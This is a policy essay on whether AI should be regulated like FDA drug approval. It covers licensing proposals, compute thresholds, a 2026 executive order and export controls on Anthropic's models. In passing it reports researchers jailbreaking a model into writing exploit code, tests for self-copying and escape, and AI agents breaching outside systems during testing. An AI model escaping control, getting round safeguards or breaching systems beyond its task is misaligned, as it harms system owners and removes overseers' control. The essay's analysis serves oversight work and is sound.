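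Consultants can have divided loyalties too. Staff of a House of Representatives committee reported in 2022 that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time.

An AI regulator would probably need cloud computing to run its tests. The main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the regulator would depend on companies whose AI products it has to oversee, a problem the FDA does not have. A government could reduce this dependence by running the most sensitive tests on its own computers.

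### What the courts would allow

For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. AI Now also discusses the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

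AI Now cited the FDA's claim that tests designed and run within a single laboratory count as medical "devices" as an example of a decision open to challenge. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule containing this claim, citing *Loper Bright*. A few days later, the Supreme Court largely upheld the FDA's refusal to authorise flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The makers argued that the agency had changed its requirements partway through, but they could not deny that they needed its approval, because Congress had required it in a 2009 law.

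Both cases support AI Now's advice that Congress should delegate power to an AI regulator expressly. AI Now would also have the law empower the agency to interpret any ambiguity and resolve any major question. A clause that broad would probably achieve little, because judges look for clear permission to use a particular power. It would also invite the objection that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, a risk AI Now acknowledges. The Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in June 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies, because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A law that named the AI products needing approval and the evidence their makers must supply would be safer.

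Companies could also challenge disclosure rules on free-speech grounds. Courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose plain facts about its services, and AI Now hoped that this would protect transparency rules. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws. One made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and the other made social media companies explain how they handle categories such as hate speech. The court thought both required companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A rule that required the résumé company to disclose its selection rates and test results would be easier to defend than one that required it to give its views on fairness.

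Requiring approval for AI models might count as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts almost never allow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) makes this argument against drug-style approval, on the ground that the models generate speech. The law is unsettled. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that export licences for encryption code were a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

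AI Now suggests that a rule triggered by a product's sale may be legally safer than one triggered by its marketing, like the FDA's. This would help most with applications such as résumé software, which produces scores that employers use to make decisions already governed by discrimination law. The prior restraint argument is much stronger against a rule that stops a company from releasing a general-purpose model whose main output is text.

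## Licensing frontier AI models

Under a licensing system, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI models. In 2023 some AI companies were asking for rules that could stop them from releasing a model. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he wanted outside experts to audit the results.

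Microsoft published its own plan later that month. Existing agencies would have regulated AI applications in their fields, while a new agency would have licensed the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Both companies were ahead of most rivals, and the AI Now Institute asks whether a scheme like Microsoft's would bring real scrutiny or just favour incumbents.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave a fuller argument that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They discussed requiring a licence to deploy frontier models widely, and perhaps to develop them. Frontier models are foundation models that are among the most capable of their time. They worried that developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, that nobody knows how to stop people misusing it after release, and that copies spread quickly. The critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes,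 called licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

### Applications or foundation models

AI Now doubts that drug-style approval can work for foundation models. Customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so a regulator can't test in advance for every harm the model might cause.

The FDA doesn't assess every use of a drug. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that aren't on its label, and often do. But the agency has assessed at least one use of that drug, whereas nearly everything people do with a general-purpose model would be a use that no regulator had assessed.

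The argument seems right about efficacy but weaker about danger. A regulator doesn't need to know who will use a model, or why, to test whether it can copy itself. The regulator could choose a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and test only for those. But it would struggle to weigh those dangers against the model's benefits, which is the part of the FDA's method that AI Now most admires. Such licensing would look more like the 1938 drug law, which required evidence of safety but not efficacy, than the law since 1962.

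For foundation models, AI Now suggests borrowing from financial regulation, especially its treatment of systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down many firms. It mentions scenario planning but doesn't develop the idea. Bank regulators set stricter rules for banks whose collapse would do the most damage, and test whether they could survive an imagined recession. An AI regulator might ask what would happen to hospitals, employers and banks if a base model they all relied on gave wrong answers for a week. Testing applications separately would miss this risk, because every product could pass its own trial and all of them could still fail together. This exercise would do little about a model that helps someone attack a power station, because the model would be working as its user intended.

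The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about where approval belongs. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote the paper for the British research institute after interviewing 20 experts, and they compare foundation models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices rather than with drugs. They want regulators to approve foundation models before sale, because a fault in one can spread to every product built on it. High-risk uses would need a second approval. Regulators would also get advance notice of large training runs and could make developers restrict or retire a harmful model.

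The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance costs could favour large companies, that FDA-style review might miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities, and that the regulator might rely too heavily on industry expertise. It therefore suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, more monitoring after release, and public support for independent experts.

The two institutes disagree less than they seem to. The employer or the software company can make the résumé software unfair, so someone has to test the finished product, but the ability to write malicious code is in the base model, where anyone with access can try to use it.

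Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and making a licence depend on the results. They think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are too poorly understood to estimate their probability, the risks can spread from one place to another, and many different actors share the work of building and running a system. They don't rule out approval regulation, but they expect it to need better tests and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation.

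*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer submits the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of its capabilities, and safety and security measures. It can't start without the regulator's permission.
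2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out how the company may release it and what safety measures must continue.

The early start matters because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally, before anyone applied to release it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to test each one, and better evaluation techniques are among its most urgent recommendations. It also acknowledges that developers might use models internally without permission, that the computing threshold might cover safe models, and that the process could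 slow American companies down.

*Certified Safe* makes the aviation precedent look more reassuring than it is. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a count that excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. An AI regulator short of experts would also be tempted to delegate checks to the companies it regulates.

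### Which models a licence would cover

A licensing law needs a regulatory perimeter, which defines the firms and products it covers. AI Now points out that if every company that develops AI for its own use counted as part of the AI market, Walmart would be an AI company. President Biden's 2023 executive order instead used a computing threshold, requiring developers to report on models whose training used more than 10^26 operations in total. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

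AI Now wrongly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed. The mistake is an easy one, because the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also had a threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the training threshold in:

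10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A machine that performed 10^26 operations per second would be as fast as a million of those clusters.

Counting operations is attractive because a developer knows roughly how many it will need before training starts, when there is no model to test. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. According to *Certified Safe*, the computation used in training had been growing more than fourfold a year, and algorithms were improving about as quickly. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2026.

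Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In 2024 AI Now had complained that that threshold was too high to cover any model then in operation. It also argued that risk depends closely on where people use a system, which a count of operations can't measure.

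President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law on frontier AI later that year. Under the law as passed, a developer could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without it counting as a frontier model. A threshold based on tested capabilities would avoid this problem, but no one could apply it until the developer had trained the model. It is probably best to use a lower, regularly revised count of operations to decide who must notify the regulator before training, and capability tests to decide who needs permission to release.

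### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration seemed to be considering an FDA-style system. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested on 6 May that the government might vet new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", a remark quoted in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Some officials regarded Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, as a national security emergency.

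The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony that day. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, replied that the leaked draft didn't support this description. Participation was voluntary, and one clause barred reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security describes that clause as a later addition, but Görgen quotes it from the draft.

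Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the government's maximum period of early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials the lead agencies must consult.

Under the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and that release may come well before the public one.

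| | FDA review of a new drug | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit | The company must apply before selling the drug | The developer can decline to take part |
| Burden of proof | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The government assesses cyber abilities; the developer has nothing to prove |
| Power to refuse | The company can't sell the drug without approval | None |
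| Published reasons | The agency publishes reviews and, since 2025, rejection letters | The testing is classified, and the order requires no published decision |

Görgen thinks the choice of regulator is the most fundamental difference. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies work in secret by default. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

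Just Security argues that Congress or the administration should make the review mandatory, since a voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer. Cyber ability is easier to test than most dangers because a model either exploits a software vulnerability or doesn't. That is a good reason to start with cybersecurity, but a test result wouldn't settle whether to allow a release. The same skill helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, so a regulator would still have to decide how much of that ability the public should have.

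### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different power to take two models out of use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

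The government acted under export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found in its tests that less capable models could do the same. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

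Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that he also wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This was less than a month after an order that disclaimed licensing. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

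Most of the detail about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the danger. The government had not published its directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared. Outsiders could not tell whether the suspension was justified, or what another company would have to do to avoid one.

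The episode also complicates AI Now's view that an AI regulator would be weak once a model is released. The government got a model out of use within hours, whereas the FDA took years to withdraw Makena. But the order worked so quickly only because customers had no downloaded copies to keep running.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argues that no developer can prevent every jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards), so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. In its later statement, the company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and called for binding rules on all frontier developers. Other companies might conclude that volunteering a model for testing could give the government a reason to suspend it.

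### Proposals at the end of 2026

By September the debate had widened to include whether companies should slow AI development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Some states already have binding rules. California's 2025 law makes large frontier developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. These laws produce some of the information AI Now wants, but developers don't need a state's approval to release a model. Florida has gone further by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

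The case for overseeing development as well as release is growing. AI companies disclosed in September that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Approval before sale would have come too late to prevent this. The FDA's check on a company's plans before it tests a drug on people is a better precedent. An AI regulator could similarly check that a developer can contain a powerful model before testing begins.

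Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has called for FDA-style approval of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration could instead agree on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them. Brokers fund FINRA, and most who deal with the public must join. This model differs from the systemic-risk rules that AI Now had in mind, and it carries an obvious danger of capture by the industry. FINRA has some protection because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves most of its rules. An AI version would need compulsory membership and a similar overseer to be much more than a trade association.

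In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) wants a government commission, ideally with five members and protection from political pressure. He doubts that Congress can still make such a commission independent, given the Supreme Court's recent decisions. The president could promise not to remove members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

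In December 2026 Anna Lenhart, the lead author of AI Now's report, joined Asad Ramzanali in calling for a new expert agency. Lenhart had by then worked as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Anna Lenhart*. Her 2024 report took no position on whether to create an agency. A new agency could start without the power to license models, as the FDA started without the power to approve drugs.

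The president could also veto any bill to create an agency. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance for lighter rules aimed at the main concerns.
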